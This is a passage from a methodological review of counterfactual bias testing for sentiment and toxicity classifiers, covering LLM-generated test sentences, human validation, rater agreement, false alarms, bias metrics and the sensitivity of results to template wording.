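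People can notice a change of tone that software misses, but they also miss things and disagree. Kardkovács and colleagues call a sentence about a halal deli an error because it was meant to represent Christians but never mentions them. They also list it among their examples of bias in sentiment systems. The three raters in the LaMDA study were all white citizens of Western countries, and the researchers acknowledge that this could have affected which replacements the raters considered neutral.

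Human review also becomes harder as test sets grow. *Toward Systematic Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Parziale, Catolino and colleagues, 2025) presents CAFFE, a tool that automatically generates tests for chat models according to what a user wants from the conversation. For *SCOPE*, Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o mini to write 241,280 prompts in matched pairs. Two researchers checked all 1,508 combinations of topic and groups that the model worked from, but the paper reports no human check of the finished prompts.

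### Bias in the generator

A language model that writes bias tests has its own biases, which can appear in the test sentences. BTC-SAM asks a model for stereotypes, but the model also added some that nobody requested. When it rewrote a sentence about Latino friends who went salsa dancing to be about white friends, it had them go to "the American club", as if white were the default for Americans. It also wrongly linked Ramadan, which Muslims observe, to Sikhism.

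Conversely, a generator may avoid unpleasant text about some groups. Kardkovács and colleagues chose their two generators partly because these models did not refuse too many prompts about stereotypes. A more cautious model might write fewer or milder sentences about groups it treats as sensitive, and the test would then not measure how a system handles hostile text about them.

Researchers sometimes ask a model for positive text, which also limits how testers can use it. In the part of *AfriStereo* (2025) that people supplied, a typical pair contrasts "business-oriented" with "not business-oriented". The model-written part pairs negative stereotypes with praise, such as "Fulani herders are patient, resilient caretakers of the land". A sentiment system should score the praise higher than the stereotype, so the two can't serve as a counterfactual pair.

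A generator may also share biases with the system under test, since both may have learned from similar text. Kardkovács and colleagues argue that it does not matter which model writes a test case, as long as the case is valid. This is true of a single pair, because the invariance rule applies whoever wrote the sentences, but it is less convincing for a whole test set, because the generator determines which situations and stereotypes the set leaves out.

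Studies of other tasks show that test results can depend on which model writes the test. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts for a translation test and then translate them. On average, each model ranked higher on its own texts than on those by the other two. The advantage was 0.09 to 0.24 places in the three-way ranking when an independent program scored the translations, and 0.26 to 0.55 places when the model that wrote the texts also scored them. Choosing more varied texts reduced the advantage but did not eliminate it. *Silencer* (2025) also reports that models generally did better on tests they had written.

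Neither study measured social bias, and there seems to be no comparable measurement for bias probes. A simple experiment would be to have several models write tests from the same specification and check whether the same systems and groups come out worst each time. BTC-SAM's two generators could provide the sentences, but its comparison of violation rates with earlier test sets uses only ChatGPT's sentences.

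## How people check the generated sentences

Every method of generating sentences produces some bad pairs, which can make a fair system look biased. To find them, a tester needs to ask four things:

- Are the sentences grammatical? ASTRAEA, the grammar-based tool, produced some that began "The The paralegal".
- Do they make sense? "Secretary of the tour car" is grammatical but meaningless.
- Do they express the intended feeling? The Equity Evaluation Corpus lists "serious" as a word for sadness, but a serious conversation need not be a sad one.
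- Should both versions get the same answer? The sentences about the blind and autistic students' paintings are grammatical, sensible and positive, but only one calls the paintings "vibrant".

The test relies on the invariance rule, which applies only if both versions of a sentence should get the same answer. Researchers seldom ask raters whether a pair meets this condition. Most studies show people one sentence at a time and ask how well it reads.

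### Ratings of grammar and sense

Kiritchenko and Mohammad checked only the grammar of the Equity Evaluation Corpus. They assumed that "My daughter feels devastated" and "My son feels devastated" express equally strong feelings.

Soremekun and colleagues ran ASTRAEA's sentences through Grammarly and reported that 97.4% were grammatically valid. But that figure is the average of Grammarly's scores for 11 sets of sentences, not the share of sentences without errors. Grammarly also flagged American spellings such as "laborer", which are not errors. The scores ranged from 90 to 100, and the lowest was for the neutral sentences, which also had the highest rate of violations in the sentiment tests. Soremekun and colleagues state that grammatical errors do not affect the fairness checks, but a name may more easily change the output of a system that handles ungrammatical text poorly.

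ASTRAEA's developers recruited 205 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to check whether the sentences made sense. Each person rated 30 sentences from 1 (completely nonsensical) to 10 (perfectly sensible). Ten of the sentences came from the hand-written Winogender set, and ASTRAEA generated the other 20.

| Sentences | Number | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winogender | 10 | 7.8 | 8.5 |
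| ASTRAEA, caused a violation | 10 | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| ASTRAEA, caused no violation | 10 | 6.1 | 6.5 |

The sentences behind the violations scored slightly higher than the others, which suggests that nonsense did not cause the violations. But ten sentences are very few to represent more than 100,000 violations. The 205 raters give a precise estimate of what people think of those ten, but little information about the rest. Even if all ten had been flawless, as many as 26% of the violations could have involved a flawed sentence, because at that rate a random sample of ten would still contain no flawed sentences about 5% of the time (0.74¹⁰ ≈ 0.05). Having fewer raters judge more sentences would have been a better use of the same effort.

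Soremekun and colleagues also describe the generated sentences as 81% as sensible as the human ones, which is 6.3 divided by 7.8. The scale starts at 1, so a completely nonsensical sentence would still count as 13% as sensible as a human one.

Asyrofi and colleagues used fewer raters and many more texts to check BiasFinder, their tool for editing reviews and tweets. Two native English speakers, who did not know which tool had made which text, each rated 384 edited texts from each of four sets. They gave a 1 if a changed part looked absurd or inconsistent, a 2 if it looked natural but did not fully fit the rest of the text, and a 3 if the edited text was fluent.

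| Mutants | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| BiasFinder, gender | 2.32 | 2.89 | 2.61 |
| MT-NLP, gender | 1.78 | 2.28 | 2.03 |
| BiasFinder, country | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| BiasFinder, occupation | 1.46 | 2.08 | 1.77 |

Rater 1 was harsher, but both raters preferred BiasFinder's gender mutants to those from MT-NLP, so that comparison is fairly solid. Asyrofi and colleagues' verdict on the occupation mutants is not well supported. They call these mutants passable because their score of 1.77 is above 1.5, which they take to be the middle of the scale. The scale runs from 1 to 3, so its middle is 2, and the occupation mutants scored below that. Rater 1's average for them was below even 1.5.

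An average also doesn't show how many mutants are bad. With a mean of 1.77, the share of ratings that were 1 could be anywhere from 23% (if all the others were 2) to 62% (if all the others were 3). A tester needs that share to know how many pairs to throw away. Asyrofi and colleagues chose 384 mutants because a sample of that size estimates a share to within about 5 percentage points, but they reported averages.

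### How far raters agree

If two raters often disagree about the same sentence, their average means little. The simplest measure is the percentage of sentences on which they agree, but raters who accept nearly everything will agree often by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. If pₒ is the observed rate of agreement and pₑ is the rate expected by chance, then

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

Suppose two raters each accept 90% of sentences. If they chose at random, they would both accept 81% and both reject 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, then kappa is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa extends this measure to three or more raters.

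The two BiasFinder raters had a kappa of 0.55, which researchers usually call moderate agreement. Both gave every country mutant a 3, so if the kappa covers all four sets of mutants, they must have agreed less often on the other three sets than overall.

Agreement can also vary greatly with the question. For *GPT-HateCheck* (2024), researchers had a language model write test sentences for hate speech detectors and asked three people about each one. Fleiss' kappa was 0.63 on whether a sentence was hateful, but only 0.05 on whether it was the kind of statement the model was meant to write. On the second question, all three raters gave the same answer for 49.3% of the sentences, which means that any two of them agreed about 66% of the time. Chance alone would have produced about 64%, so a majority vote on that question is almost useless. *SEAHateCheck* (2026), a similar set for Southeast Asian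 languages, also reports lower agreement on whether sentences matched their intended target and purpose.

Low agreement may mean that a sentence is ambiguous, that the question is unclear, or that a rater was careless. To find out which, *Hatemoji* (2021), a set of 3,930 test sentences with emoji, interviewed its three raters one by one about the 289 sentences that had drawn a disagreement or a complaint that they were unrealistic. The interviews showed that 119 of these were at fault, so they were replaced and the raters judged the replacements. For *Multilingual HateCheck* (2022), language experts reviewed the disputed sentences and concluded that most of the disagreements came from raters who had not followed the guidelines. *Multilingual HateCheck* therefore kept every sentence, but published the raters' labels so that others could make a different choice.

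### Asking whether both versions deserve the same answer

A tester can check indirectly whether changing the group named in a sentence changes its label by having people label every version separately. *HateCheck* (2020) reports that five trained raters did this for the original hate speech suite, judging whether each of 3,901 sentences was hateful, with a kappa of 0.93. By confirming the label for each group's version, they also confirmed that the label stayed the same across groups. For 22 sentences, fewer than four of the five raters agreed with the intended label. The researchers removed these and every other sentence from the same templates, 173 in all, because removing only the 22 would have left some groups with fewer tests than others.

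Fryer and colleagues showed raters each internet comment beside its rewrite and asked whether the two should have the same toxicity label, with "yes", "no" and "unsure" as options. An "unsure" majority counted as a "no". For comments about Islam, the answer was "yes" for 96.3% of the LaMDA rewrites that raters judged on this question, and for all of those made by swapping words from a list.

These figures are high partly because the test was easy. There were only two labels, and every original comment was harmless, so a rewrite could fail only by becoming toxic. Fryer and colleagues had left out toxic comments because some were toxic only due to a slur, and removing the slur would have changed the correct label. Testing with sentiment scores is harder, because two versions can deserve the same label but different scores.

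The table shows what each team asked about its sentences.

| Study | Grammar | Sense | Intended label | Same answer for both versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad | Yes | No | No | No |
| Soremekun and colleagues | By software | Yes | No | No |
| Asyrofi and colleagues | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| *HateCheck* | No | Raters could flag problems | Yes | Indirectly |
| Fryer and colleagues | Yes | Yes | From earlier ratings | Yes |

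None of the three sentiment studies in the table checked whether both versions should get the same answer. Kardkovács and colleagues, who also test sentiment systems, came closer, because the two reviewers of the BTC-SAM sentences marked each one valid or invalid. But that one label covers several questions, so readers cannot tell how many of the removed test cases were unnatural and how many had a swap that changed the right answer.

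In *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022) reworded existing templates and kept the versions that a majority of a small group of experts in language processing accepted. This produced 90 new templates, 40 of them for sentiment analysis. The experts voted on the quality of the rewording, not on whether "he" and "she" should get the same score in the finished sentences.

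Human judgments on this point need care because people have the same biases that the test is looking for. If raters see "The woman feels annoyed" and "The man feels annoyed" separately and judge the woman to be angrier, their judgment may only reflect a stereotype, not a flaw in the pair. It is safer to show them both sentences together and ask what differs besides the group. Raters could point to a word in the sentences about the two students' paintings, but not in those about the annoyed man and woman.

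### False alarms among the violations

Bad pairs can be rare in a test set and still cause most of its violations. Suppose 5% of 10,000 pairs are bad, and a system gives different labels to 40% of the bad pairs but only 2% of the good ones. The test will report 200 violations from bad pairs and 190 from good ones. About 95% of the pairs in a random sample would be good, but more than half of the reported violations would be false alarms. A tester should therefore check a separate sample drawn only from the violations. Asyrofi and colleagues sampled from all of BiasFinder's mutants, so their ratings do not show how fluent the mutants that caused violations were.

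Two studies of other language tests suggest how common false alarms can be. Huang, He and colleagues (2022), in *AEON*, examined four techniques that change words in a text in ways that should not affect the answer. In 8,000 tests of systems for sentiment analysis and two other tasks, the techniques reported 3,262 errors. The researchers took 500 of these and had three people do the system's task on each changed text. They counted a reported error as a false alarm if the majority answer differed from the original label, because this meant the change had altered the right answer. They found that 44% were false alarms. In one film review, a technique had replaced "powerful" with "terrible" but kept the positive label as the right answer.

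The number of tests that exposed real errors would be about 1,827 of the 8,000, not 1,435 as the paper reports. The paper's figure is 44% of 3,262, so it is the estimated number of false alarms, and subtracting it from 3,262 leaves 1,827.

Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, found a similar problem with GPT-4 and two other models from before 2025. They inspected more than 900 violations of 36 metamorphic relations and judged 62% to be real faults. The most common cause of false alarms was a bad change to the input, such as misspelling "capital" as "apitpul" in a question about Chile. They took three violations from every combination of model, task and relation, so rare kinds counted as much as common ones. The share of real faults among all the violations could therefore be higher or lower than 62%. A follow-up,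 *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), concludes that false alarms are neither more nor less of a problem with language models than with older systems.

Repeating a test does not filter out violations with bad inputs. When Cho and colleagues reran the violations, 46% of those with a bad input failed all ten times, compared with 21% of the real faults. A model may make a real mistake in only some runs, while a bad input is present in every run.

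Neither study covers bias probes, and Cho and colleagues deliberately left out papers that test only for fairness. A template that changes one name probably produces fewer false alarms than a technique that replaces adjectives. Sentences that a language model has rewritten freely could have a false alarm rate closer to those in the two studies.

### Scoring sentences with software

Checking thousands of sentences by hand is slow, so Huang and colleagues built AEON, a program that gives each changed text one score for how well it keeps the original meaning and another for how natural it sounds.

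For meaning, it finds every changed word and takes a short stretch of text around it, usually five words long. A language model turns the old and new stretches into embeddings, and the program measures how similar they are. It does the same for the full texts. With the settings in the paper,

meaning score = 0.1 × (least similar stretch) + 0.2 × (average stretch) + 0.7 × (whole text).

The short stretches matter because two long texts that differ in one word look almost identical overall, even if that word is "not". To score naturalness, the program hides each word in turn and has BERT estimate how likely that word is in the gap. The score is 0.6 times the lowest probability plus 0.4 times the average.

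Across five datasets, AEON's meaning score had an average correlation of 0.92 with human ratings, and its naturalness score averaged 0.82. These correlations overstate how well AEON separates good sentences from bad. A more useful measure here is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that AEON ranks a randomly chosen good case above a randomly chosen bad one. Guessing would give 0.5. On the two sentiment datasets, AEON's AUC was 0.82 and 0.84 for meaning but only 0.59 and 0.58 for naturalness.

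Filtering the 500 reported errors with AEON reduced false alarms from 44% of the errors to 26.2% of those that remained. Huang and colleagues appear to have set the filter's cut-offs using the same 500 cases, so it may do less well on new ones.

Such a filter would have two more problems in a bias test. The swap changes the meaning of a sentence, and a similarity score cannot separate that intended change from an unwanted one near it. The naturalness score could also reflect the bias being tested. AEON relies on BERT, which gave "his" a much higher probability than "her" in the sentence about a doctor flying home. AEON would probably rate the version with "her" as less natural, and a strict filter might remove it. The test would then lose some of the sentences most likely to reveal a bias.

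### Who does the rating

Researchers often rate their own sentences, as three authors did in the LaMDA study and two in the BTC-SAM study. They understand the task, but they know what each sentence is supposed to show and may read that into it. Paid raters don't have this problem, but they may work fast. The people who rated ASTRAEA's sentences took about seven and a half minutes on average, or 15 seconds per sentence, which is enough time to spot nonsense but perhaps not a subtle difference between two versions.

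Some questions require knowledge that only certain raters have. BTC-SAM replaced a Sunday school teacher who taught the Bible with a "Friday school" teacher who taught the Quran. Kardkovács and colleagues call "Friday school" an invention because, as far as they know, Muslims have no recognized equivalent of Sunday school. Muslim raters from several countries could have confirmed or corrected this. Similarly, BiasFinder's country mutants got perfect scores from two native English speakers, but a fluent sentence with the name "Keyghobad" tests for bias against Iranians only if the name suggests Iran.

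Raters' backgrounds also affect what they regard as neutral. In one comment, LaMDA replaced "Muslim" with "American" and replaced a list that included Saudi Arabia and Qatar with "Democrats, Republicans, Supreme court". Fryer and colleagues present this as a neutral substitution, but readers outside the United States might not see it that way. The researchers recommend a more diverse group of reviewers than their own, who understand both the task and the social issues involved.

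Including raters from the groups that the sentences name helps, but one person cannot speak for a whole group. A majority vote can also override what that person knows. If the only Muslim among three raters objects to a sentence about a mosque and the other two see nothing wrong with it, the sentence stays in.

### A protocol for checking a test set

A tester could combine the best of these practices in the following way:

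1. Draw two samples, 400 pairs at random from the whole test set and 400 at random from the violations. Mix them, so that raters don't know which pairs caused a violation.
2. Show each sentence alone. Ask whether it is grammatical, whether it makes sense, whether the feeling is positive, neutral or negative, and which group the person seems to belong to. Give the two versions to different raters, so that nobody simply repeats an earlier answer.
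3. Show the two versions together. Ask, "Apart from the person's group, do these sentences express the same feeling equally strongly?" Raters who answer "no" should mark the words that make the difference.
4. Use at least three raters for every question, none of whom helped to generate the sentences, and include members of the groups named. An odd number avoids ties. *SGHateCheck* (2024), a hate speech test set for Singapore's languages, had far more undecided cases in Tamil, where each sentence had only two raters.
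5. Start with a practice round. Fryer and colleagues held two, with 50 to 100 examples each, and discussed the disagreements before the real work began.
6. Report kappa and the plain rate of agreement for each question separately. If raters barely agree on a question, rewrite it and ask again.
7. Set the rule for dropping pairs before looking at the ratings. For example, keep a pair only if a majority approves it on every question, and count "unsure" as a "no". If a member of a named group objects, discuss the pair before deciding. When the fault lies in a template, remove all the sentences made from it, for every group.
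8. Correct the number of violations. If a system had 10,000 violations and the raters rejected 120 of the 400 they checked (30%), the tester should report about 7,000, with a margin of error of roughly 450 either way.

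## How differences in output are scored

After discarding the bad pairs, a tester has to reduce thousands of outputs to a few numbers. The usual measures can give different results for which system, or even which sentence, shows the most bias. The invented scores below run from −1 to 1, and the system labels a sentence positive if its score is above zero and negative otherwise.

| Name | "… feels delighted" | "Lunch with … was fine" | "… feels miserable" |
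|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 0.90 | 0.03 | −0.90 |
| Beth | 0.85 | 0.04 | −0.30 |
| Carol | 0.95 | 0.05 | −0.70 |
| Diane | 0.90 | 0.04 | −0.50 |
| Alan | 0.70 | −0.02 | −0.40 |
| Brian | 0.65 | −0.01 | −0.80 |
| Carl | 0.75 | 0.01 | −0.60 |
| David | 0.70 | 0.02 | −0.60 |

Pairing every woman with every man gives 16 pairs per sentence. The tester can average the score differences (women minus men), count the pairs with different labels, or subtract the lowest score from the highest.

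| Measure | Delighted | Lunch | Miserable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean paired difference | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.08 |
| Pairs with different labels | 0% | 50% | 0% | 17% |
| Range across names | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.60 | 0.32 |

A different sentence comes out worst under each measure. The choice of measure should depend on how people use the system. A company that sees only the labels would treat people differently only on the lunch sentence. If a manager sees average scores, the gap on the delighted sentence matters more.

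### Error rates for each group

When the sentences have correct labels, the tester can compare mistakes instead of scores. Dixon and colleagues did this for toxicity with two sums, the false positive equality difference (FPED) and the false negative equality difference (FNED):

FPED = sum over all groups of |FPR − FPR of the group|

FNED = sum over all groups of |FNR − FNR of the group|

For toxicity, the false positive rate (FPR) on the whole test set is the share of harmless sentences that the system labels toxic. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of toxic sentences that it misses.

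In the invented table, the first two sentences should be labeled positive and the third negative. The system wrongly gives a negative label to 2 of the 8 positive sentences about men and none of the 8 about women, so the overall false negative rate is 12.5%. FNED is |12.5% − 0%| + |12.5% − 25%|, or 25 percentage points. FPED is zero because the system never gives a positive label to a negative sentence, so a tester who reported only FPED would find no bias.

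FNED and FPED can also give different results on real systems. Czarnowska, Vyas and Shah (2021), in *Quantifying Social Biases in NLP*, tested a sentiment classifier on sentences about different gender identities. FNED showed a clear problem with sentences that used the term "cis", while FPED showed none.

Czarnowska and colleagues also note that both sums grow with the number of groups. If each group's rate differs from the overall rate by 2 percentage points, FPED is 0.2 for 10 groups and 1.0 for 50. Dividing by the number of groups fixes this, but many researchers have used the original versions. Seshadri and colleagues, for example, report an FPED of 7.69 for one set of toxicity templates. That would be an average gap of about 15 percentage points per term if there were 50 identity terms, or 77 if there were 10.

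### Perturbation scores

*Perturbation Sensitivity Analysis to Detect Unintended Model Biases* (Prabhakaran, Hutchinson and Mitchell, 2019) proposed four measures for texts in which a name replaces the original mention of a person. Let x be the original text, xₙ the version with name n, and f the system's score.

- Score sensitivity, for one name, is the average of f(xₙ) − f(x) over all the texts.
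- Score deviation is the standard deviation of f(xₙ) across the names, averaged over the texts.
- Score range is the highest f(xₙ) minus the lowest, averaged over the texts.
- Label distance is 1 − |A ∩ Bₙ| / |A ∪ Bₙ|, averaged over the names. A is the set of texts that the system calls toxic in their original form, and Bₙ is the set it calls toxic with name n.

The invented table has a score deviation of 0.11 and a score range of 0.32. The other two measures need an original text, which a template doesn't have.

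Prabhakaran and colleagues took 1,000 comments from each of four online sources and replaced a pronoun in each with the names of controversial public figures. The gap between a comment's highest and lowest scores averaged 0.10 to 0.12 for a toxicity model and 0.36 to 0.42 for a sentiment model. They conclude that the sentiment model was much more sensitive to names. But its scores ran from −1 to 1, twice the width of the toxicity scale, and adjusting for this reduces the difference in sensitivity from more than threefold to less than twofold. The gap also depends on how many names are tested, since adding a name can widen it but never narrow it.

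Label distance was between 10% and 40%, depending on the score at which a comment counted as toxic. The formula ignores comments that are not toxic in either version, so label distance is higher than the share of all comments that changed label. Suppose 10 of 1,000 comments count as toxic with the pronoun. With a name, 8 of them still do, and so does 1 other comment. The label distance is 1 − 8/11, or 27%, although only 3 of the 1,000 comments changed label.

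### What each measure compares

Czarnowska and colleagues found 26 measures in the research on bias in language systems and showed that 22 of them are variations on three kinds of comparison.

| Comparison | What the tester compares | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pairwise | Each group with every other group | Mean paired difference |
| Background | Each group with a baseline, such as the whole test set or a privileged group | FPED and FNED |
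| Multi-group | All the groups at once | Score range |

Within each kind, the tester chooses a quantity φ to calculate for each group, such as an error rate or an average score, and a function d to compare the results. The general pairwise measure is

(sum over all pairs of groups of d(φ(group 1), φ(group 2))) / number of pairs.

Each kind has two versions. The group version calculates φ from all of a group's sentences and then compares the groups. The counterfactual version compares the groups separately for each template or original text and then averages the results.

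The choice of d can affect the result as much as the choice of φ. Error rates of 0.1% and 0.2% have a ratio of 2, while rates of 40% and 50% have a ratio of only 1.25, although the second difference is a hundred times larger. Czarnowska and colleagues therefore warn against reporting ratios without the original rates. They recommend using at least one measure based on labels and one based on probabilities, since a shift in probability may be too small to change any label. They also recommend reporting each group's result, because an average over many groups can hide a serious problem affecting one of them.

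### Differences between names from the same group

A system may also respond differently to two names from the same group. Prabhakaran and colleagues report sentiment scores for "I hate" followed by a singer's name. The score was −0.10 for Katy Perry, −0.30 for Justin Timberlake, −0.40 for Taylor Swift and −0.60 for Rihanna. A tester who compared only Timberlake and Rihanna would see a gap of 0.30 between a man and a woman, but the gap between Perry and Rihanna, both women, is 0.50.

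The remedy is to measure the gaps within each group as well. For the invented table, the average sizes of the gaps, ignoring their direction, are:

| Names compared | Delighted | Lunch | Miserable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A woman and a man | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Two women or two men | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

On the delighted sentence, changing the gender changes the score four times as much as changing the name alone. On the miserable sentence, the scores for two names of the same gender differ slightly more than the scores for a man's name and a woman's, so in this case the system is sensitive to names but shows no sign of gender bias.

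Counts of changed labels need the same control. Suppose a system rates a review positive with 24 of 30 women's names and 24 of 30 men's names. It treats the genders identically overall, yet the labels differ in 288 of the 900 pairs (32%) that match a woman's name with a man's. BiasFinder, the tool that edits reviews and tweets, would report all 288 as gender violations. Asyrofi and colleagues, who developed it, acknowledge that some violations may be ordinary errors, and they tested accurate models to reduce that risk. But they report no comparison between names of the same gender.

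The control can also hide a real difference if the tester looks only at pairs. If the system rated the review positive with 27 of the 30 women's names (90%) and 24 of the 30 men's names (80%), labels would differ in 26.0% of mixed pairs and an average of 25.9% of same-gender pairs. These pair figures are almost equal despite the 10-point gap between the groups, so a tester should also compare the groups' rates directly.

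### Why totals grow with the word list

BiasFinder's occupation test makes 79 versions of each text, one per job title, which gives 3,081 pairs. If a system gives one version a different label from all the others, this produces 78 violations. With 10 jobs, it would produce 9. In general, if k of n versions get one label and the rest get the other, the number of violations is k × (n − k).

For a BERT model trained on film reviews, Asyrofi and colleagues report 200,400 occupation violations from 14,319 templates. Each affected template produced between 78 and 1,560 (39 × 40) violations, so the total could come from as few as 129 templates (1%) or as many as 2,569 (18%).

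Comparing total violations instead of rates can reverse which models look more biased. Across five models, the tool found 723,416 occupation violations in film reviews and 95,106 in tweets, which makes the models trained on reviews look far more biased. However, only 202 tweets could be made into templates, and as a share of all possible pairs, the violation rate is about 0.3% for reviews and 3.1% for tweets.

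These rates assume that the tool counted each pair once, not in both orders. Since k × (79 − k) is always even, counting both orders would make every occupation total a multiple of four. Several are not, including the 16,938 violations for BERT on tweets.

### Thresholds

The number of violations also depends on the tolerance τ, the largest difference that a test allows. In the invented table, the choice of τ changes which sentence looks worse. At a tolerance of 0.10, the delighted sentence has 15 violations in 16 pairs and the miserable one has 8. At 0.25, the delighted sentence has only 1, while the miserable one still has 8.

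Soremekun and colleagues ran ASTRAEA's missing-word test on four versions of BERT and found that the violation rate fell steeply as the tolerance rose. This happened in both the random phase and the second phase, which favors words that have already led to violations.

| Tolerance τ | Random phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 55% | 57% |
| 0.10 | 35% | 41% |
| 0.15 | 23% | 31% |
| 0.20 | 15% | 27% |
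| 0.25 | 10% | 22% |
| 0.30 | 7% | 19% |

The tolerance also affects how useful the second phase appears. At a tolerance of 0.05, the second phase barely improves on random testing, but at 0.30 it finds violations almost three times as often. A rate at one tolerance would show neither pattern, so a tester should report rates at several tolerances.

Measures based on labels have another threshold, the score at which one label changes to another. Dixon and colleagues set it for each model at the point where the rates of false positives and false negatives were equal. But many users of a toxicity model sort comments by score and never apply a threshold. For them, Dixon and colleagues proposed a measure based on the AUC, which here is the probability that a toxic comment scores higher than a harmless one.

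Calculating the AUC separately for each group can miss a bias. In a simulation by Dixon and colleagues, a model gave higher toxicity scores to all comments containing "short" than to those containing "tall" or "average". It still ranked toxic comments above harmless ones within each set, so the AUC was 0.93 for all three. Their pinned AUC mixes a group's comments with an equal number drawn from the whole collection. It was lower, at 0.79 for "short" and 0.84 for the other two, because the mixed sets included harmless comments with "short" that scored higher than toxic comments without it.

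*Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* introduced further measures that need no cut-off. One of them, the average equality gap, depends on how often a text from one group scores higher than a text from the others, not on how much higher. In the invented table, every woman's score is higher than every man's on both the delighted and lunch sentences, so the measure takes its most extreme value on each, even though the average gap is 0.20 for the delighted sentences and only 0.04 for the lunch sentences.

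### Significance and size

A significance test estimates how easily chance could produce a difference, not whether the difference is large enough to matter. Of the seven attributes Czarnowska and colleagues tested, nationality had the least effect on the bias measures. Yet for one sentiment classifier, the p-value for nationality was about 10⁻¹⁴, so chance is very unlikely to explain the difference.

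The p-value can mislead if the test treats related sentences as independent. A paired t-test on the 48 mixed pairs in the invented table gives a p-value below 0.005, which looks like strong evidence that the system favors women. But the pairs contain only eight names, and each name appears in 12 pairs. If the system happens to score "Brian" low, that affects all 12 pairs containing the name.

A fairer test shuffles the names between the two groups. Of the 70 ways to divide eight names into two groups of four, 12 produce an average gap of at least 0.08 in either direction. A gap this large would therefore appear 17% of the time if gender made no difference, so eight names are too few to show whether gender matters.

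Sentences from the same template are related in the same way. Of the 1,584 gender comparisons that Kiritchenko and Mohammad made for each system, 1,540 came from just seven templates, 220 from each. If a system mishandles the wording of one template, the error can affect all 220. Statisticians estimate the loss of information with the formula

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ),

where n is the number of comparisons, m is the number per template, and ρ is the correlation between comparisons from the same template. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 1,540 comparisons would carry as much information as about 67 independent ones. The strict cut-off that Kiritchenko and Mohammad applied corrects for testing many systems, not for this problem.

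Czarnowska and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging over the terms for each group, which left one score per group for each of 60 templates. These scores support a conclusion about other sentences of the same kind, but not about other names, because averaging removes the variation among names. Generalizing to both requires many templates, many names, and an analysis that accounts for variation in each.

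### Whether more violations make a better tool

Soremekun et al. and Asyrofi et al. both judge their tools mainly by how many violations the tools find. This is normal in software testing, where tests are meant to expose faults. Each violation gives a developer a specific input to investigate.

Soremekun and colleagues also argue that there is no good alternative. Testers of ordinary programs often measure how much of the code a test runs, and researchers have adapted the idea to neural networks by measuring how many neurons a test activates. But there is no evidence that either measure shows how thoroughly a test checks for unfairness.

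The weakness of this argument is that one fault can cause thousands of violations, as a single odd job title does in BiasFinder. In ASTRAEA's evaluation, the second phase found 54% more violations than the random phase but tried about 20% fewer distinct pairs of sensitive words. Soremekun and colleagues take this as a sign that the tool had learned which words cause violations. It may also have found the same faults repeatedly, since they designed that phase to look for violations similar to earlier ones.

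A developer can also raise the count through poor testing, such as using a longer word list, a lower tolerance or clumsy sentences that confuse the system. Reporting a rate corrects for the number of tests but not for a lower tolerance or clumsy sentences.

The number of distinct problems that people confirm would be a better standard for tools that find examples to fix. A tool that measures bias should also give accurate results on systems whose bias is already known. A tester could build such a system by replacing every name and gendered word with the same neutral placeholder before the sentiment model processes the text. The model could no longer respond to gender through those words, so any remaining violation would point to some other difference between the two sentences. The tester could then subtract a fixed amount from the score of every sentence about a woman and check whether the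 tool reports a gap of that size.

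## How results change with the wording of the sentence

Testers who report that a system scores men higher than women usually mean that this is true of the system in general, not only for seven particular templates. They can check this by rewording a template while keeping its content and the words that fill its blanks. If the test measures a property of the system, the result should stay about the same.

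Seshadri and colleagues ran this check in 2022 on four language tasks. Their 90 expert-approved rewordings changed the tense, switched between active and passive, swapped in synonyms, altered the punctuation or added a few words. They chose the rewordings without using any model's outputs, so the set is not a collection of worst cases. For each task they used a version of RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT.

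### Thirteen changed verdicts out of 40

For sentiment analysis, the researchers wrote 40 rewordings of the seven emotional templates in the Equity Evaluation Corpus. For example, "The situation makes {person} feel {emotion word}" became "{person} is feeling {emotion word} due to the situation". They trained RoBERTa on tweets from the 2018 competition and ran a separate t-test on each template. The table shows which gender got the more positive scores.

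| Original template | Verdict on original | Rewordings: men higher | Women higher | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {person} feels … | Men higher | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| {person} found himself/herself in … | Men higher | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| {person} made me feel … | Men higher | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| {person} told us all about … | Men higher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| The conversation with {person} was … | Men higher | 3 | 0 | 3 |
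| The situation makes {person} feel … | Men higher | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| I made {person} feel … | No significant difference | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Thirteen of the 40 rewordings changed the outcome. Nine changed it from favoring men to no significant difference, one from favoring men to favoring women, and three from no significant difference to favoring men.

The direction of the gap varied less across rewordings than the results of the significance tests did. Men got higher scores in 28 of the 40 rewordings and women in only one. A test result can change when a p-value moves slightly across the threshold, even if the gap is almost the same size, and the paper does not report the size of the gap for each template.

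Some rewordings also changed more than the style. The template with "himself" or "herself" had the most changed verdicts, four out of seven. At least four of its rewordings, such as "{person} is managing a … situation", drop that gendered word, so a smaller gap on those sentences would not be surprising.

### Larger shifts in other tasks

| Task | Original templates | Rewordings | Measure | Originals | Rewordings | Change in size |
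|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | 1 | 3 | Women's score minus men's | −0.037 | 0.007 | −81% |
| Toxicity | 5 | 43 | FNED, the sum of gaps in missed toxic sentences | 1.22 | 2.77 | +127% |
| Missing word | 1 | 4 | Negative traits linked more to men | 21% | 55% | +162% |

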